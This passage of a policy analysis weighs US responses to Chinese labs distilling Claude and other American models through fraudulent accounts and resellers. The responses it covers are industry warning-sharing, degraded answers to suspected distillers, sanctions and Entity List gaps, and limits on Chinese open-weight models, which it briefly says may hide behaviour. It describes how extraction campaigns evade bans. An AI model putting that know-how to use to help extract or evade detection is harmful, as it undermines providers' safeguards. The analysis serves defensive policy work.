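A lab can also buy other people's conversations with Claude without opening an account. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as harder to stop than direct attacks. By contrast, a student in Shanghai who pays for Claude with a stolen card to polish an essay commits a crime but doesn't endanger the United States.

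Some proposals would widen this mismatch. In testimony cited by Just Security, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies asked Congress to "criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service". Because those terms forbid customers to train competing models, the new crime could cover xAI's use of OpenAI's models as well as Moonshot's use of Claude.

Sokhansanj worries that Congress might define distillation as trade-secret theft to punish Chinese labs, and that American companies might then use the same definition to sue their domestic rivals.

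### Finding distillers and sharing warnings

The case for better detection depends only on the claim that somebody is using false accounts on a large scale, which is the best-supported claim in the dispute. Each company sees only its own traffic, so CNAS wants the companies to share warning signs quickly, as social-media platforms do with terrorist material. The platforms exchange hashes, which are short codes computed from a file or text. Two AI companies could compare hashes to discover that they had received the same prompt without showing each other its wording.

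Distillers send tens of thousands of variations on a prompt, and an ordinary hash changes completely if one letter of the text changes. The companies would therefore need hashes that stay similar when the prompts are similar, but such hashes reveal more about what a customer wrote.

Competition law makes rivals nervous about exchanging information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission advised that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, and Congress added a temporary exemption the next year. But distillers abuse a commercial service without using malware or breaking into a network, so warnings about them may not qualify. Sokhansanj also noted in July that Congress had extended the exemption only to September 30, 2026.

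CNAS asks the two agencies for narrow new guidance. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators went further and tried to put an antitrust exemption for AI into the annual defence bill. Guidance limited to signs of distillation is safer, because a loosely worded exemption could let the largest labs coordinate against smaller ones.

Privacy law raises a separate problem, because the Stored Communications Act restricts when a provider may disclose its customers' messages and records. The Act makes an exception for protecting the provider's own "rights or property", but it is unsettled whether this covers warnings to a whole industry. CNAS proposes sharing only account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, and excluding personal information about legitimate users. That limit is sensible, but a company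 often can't tell which users are legitimate until it has compared information with others.

The exchange also needs wide membership, since a distiller who loses access to Claude can move to a provider that doesn't take part. When CNAS wrote in June, xAI didn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body best placed to run the exchange. CNAS would also bring in companies such as OpenRouter, which pass customers' requests on to many models and know who the customers are. A distilling lab can avoid such companies by using free software on its own computers to pass on its requests.

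A bipartisan bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, October 2026). The guidance would help smaller American developers most, because they can't afford large security teams. CNAS warns that the guidance shouldn't describe detection methods in enough detail to help distillers avoid them.

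### Giving suspected distillers worse answers

When a company closes a suspicious account, the distiller knows at once and opens another. The company could instead keep answering but make the answers less useful for training. According to Just Security, Anthropic has been developing such measures. The trace-rewriting experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests they can work, though a lab with enough chips may be able to undo some of the harm to its model with reinforcement learning.

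The cost to honest users depends on how often the company suspects the wrong people. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and distillers run 25,000 of them, about the number in Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag

$$0.90\times 25{,}000 = 22{,}500 \text{ distillers' accounts}$$

$$0.01\times 9{,}975{,}000 = 99{,}750 \text{ honest accounts}$$

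More than four fifths of the flagged accounts would belong to honest users. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, nearly a third would. These numbers are invented, and a company that studies whole groups of accounts should make fewer mistakes. But the problem arises whenever distillers are a tiny minority of users.

An honest customer can complain about a closed account but may never notice altered answers. Researchers who test models are especially likely to be mistaken for distillers because a benchmark, like distillation, involves many similar prompts about one skill. Altered answers could spoil their results without anyone knowing. The safest course is to alter answers only for accounts that the company is already confident enough to ban, and to ask other suspected accounts to prove their identity.

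### Sanctions and export listings

Sanctions work only if the labs would lose more from them than they gain by distilling, and if the government can identify the right companies. Just Security proposes three stages:

1. The Commerce Department adds DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, so that suppliers need a licence to send them American technology and would normally be refused one.
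2. The president declares an emergency, bars American cloud companies from renting training chips to the labs, and sanctions the resellers and individual staff involved.
3. If the labs continue, the government blocks their property and bars Americans from dealing with them.

The first stage has a large gap. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't count cloud services or API access as "controlled items", so American companies might still be free to let a listed lab query their models.

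The Commerce Department put Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The September advisory nevertheless accuses the company of distilling billions of tokens from American models by mid-2026. Z.AI also went on to release GLM-5.3, which NIST identified as the open-weight model most capable of hacking, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee. The listing may have slowed Z.AI by making chips harder to get, but it evidently didn't stop the company from progressing or, if the advisory is right, from distilling.

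CNAS wants Congress to close the gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access, including access through APIs. The department's November rule doesn't appear to close it. BIS, the bureau that issued the rule, describes it as covering remote access to chips and servers. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also abolished the export classification for AI model weights, though the department had said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the earlier rule that created that classification.

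A legal ban on serving the labs would change little at Anthropic, which already refuses Chinese customers. The distillers lie about who they are, and they would do the same under a government ban. A ban would matter more for American cloud companies and resellers that don't check their customers carefully.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would have the State Department regularly assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of the companies behind them. The committee that controls the Entity List would have to decide formally whether to add those companies, and the president could block their assets.

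The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 22, 2026, but it apparently went no further. On November 15, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass it and the government to list the labs involved. On November 20, the two House committees were still recommending that the government penalize illicit extraction. By early December, the US government had apparently not sanctioned or listed any Chinese lab for distillation.

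*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* ("US bill against AI model theft raises fears that it may hinder innovation") (何, 2026) reports that critics think the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. They would prefer a test that combines deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction of a model's abilities. They also fear that the public list could rest on AI companies' accusations without independent checks, so they want a public summary of the evidence against each listed company.

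The mismatched dates in the September advisory show why such a summary would help. Errors like those matter much more in a list that can lead to sanctions.

The critics also want explicit protection for open-source and safety research. The bill poses little direct danger to American researchers because, as CNAS explains, it targets "entities of concern" with links to particular countries. A Chinese university that trained a small model on ChatGPT's answers would be at greater risk.

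### Resellers, retaliation and lost attention

CNAS and Just Security propose sanctioning the resellers as well as the labs, but resellers are easy to replace. CloseAI, one of the largest, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses. Free software provides most of what a new reseller needs, and CNAS says operators dissolve and re-form faster than companies can close their accounts. CNAS suggests extra checks on any newcomer that shares staff, servers or payment channels with a sanctioned business. These checks would probably raise the price of resold access without ending it.

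The US government could also ask the Chinese government for help. Resellers trade openly on Taobao and Xianyu, two shopping sites that Alibaba owns, and the busiest seller of Claude access has made more than 50,000 sales. Chinese officials said in July that they were open to acting in cases of theft. Asking them to close shops that sell stolen API keys would be an easy way to test that offer.

Sanctions on the labs themselves carry a much bigger risk. According to Just Security, Beijing's strongest reply would be to restrict exports of critical minerals, because the United States lacks meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets for motors and weapons. A long shortage could easily do more harm to American security than a two-month delay to a Chinese lab would prevent. Just Security proposes reducing the risk by warning the labs first and telling them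 what they must do to have the sanctions lifted.

Listed companies can also set up new subsidiaries that the restrictions don't cover, and some have done so within weeks. The Commerce Department wrote a rule to stop this, then suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. The US government is evidently willing to bargain with such controls, so it might give up a chip control to keep a sanction on distillation. It also has limited staff to enforce both, which makes Toner's warning about neglecting worse threats more pressing.

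### Restricting Chinese open-weight models

The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee compare Chinese models to Huawei's cheap network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. Their report covers Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

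The committees worry about dependence on China and about hidden behaviour in the models. Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply equally to a Chinese model that wasn't distilled from Claude. Restricting American use wouldn't take a distilled model away from the Chinese army, or from a criminal who had already downloaded it. It might discourage distillation by shrinking the market for distilled models, though Chinese labs would still have customers at home and in most other countries.

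The burden would fall largely on Americans. The committees themselves find that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. Lambert estimates that replacements are at least six months away.

The comparison with Huawei is also weaker because network equipment takes years to replace, while the committees say replacing a model can take months of work. A rule that important services must know and disclose which models they run would make it easier to replace those models later, without requiring replacement now.

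### What a small gain would justify

The case for each measure depends on how much distillation helps Chinese labs.

| Measure | Gain from distillation needed to justify it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecuting stolen keys and false identities | None, because the fraud is reason enough | Investigators' time, with few arrests |
| A CAISI study of what distillation adds | None, because the size is what it would measure | Researchers' time |
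| Narrow guidance on sharing warnings | Small | Some loss of privacy |
| Identity checks on heavy API users | Small | Delays for honest customers |
| Altered answers for accounts that deserve a ban | Small | Occasional damage to honest work |
| Sanctions on resellers | Small to moderate | Constant pursuit of replacements |
| Entity List entries for the labs | Moderate | Possible retaliation |
| Full blocking sanctions on the labs | Large | Mineral shortages and disruption for allies |
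| A ban on Chinese open-weight models | Large, and a poor fit even then | Harm to American researchers and companies |

The case for measures with larger downsides also depends on how much distillation they would prevent. If distillation saves a Chinese lab two months and sanctions stop half of it, the lab falls back by about one month. In the earlier illustration, strict enforcement of chip controls sets the same lab back about 3.6 months whether or not it distils. Sanctions that stop half of distillation would match that only if distillation saved the lab more than seven months, which is above even Epoch AI's guess under the same assumptions. Otherwise, sanctions would have to stop nearly all distillation, and CNAS's own account of how quickly resellers recover makes that unlikely.
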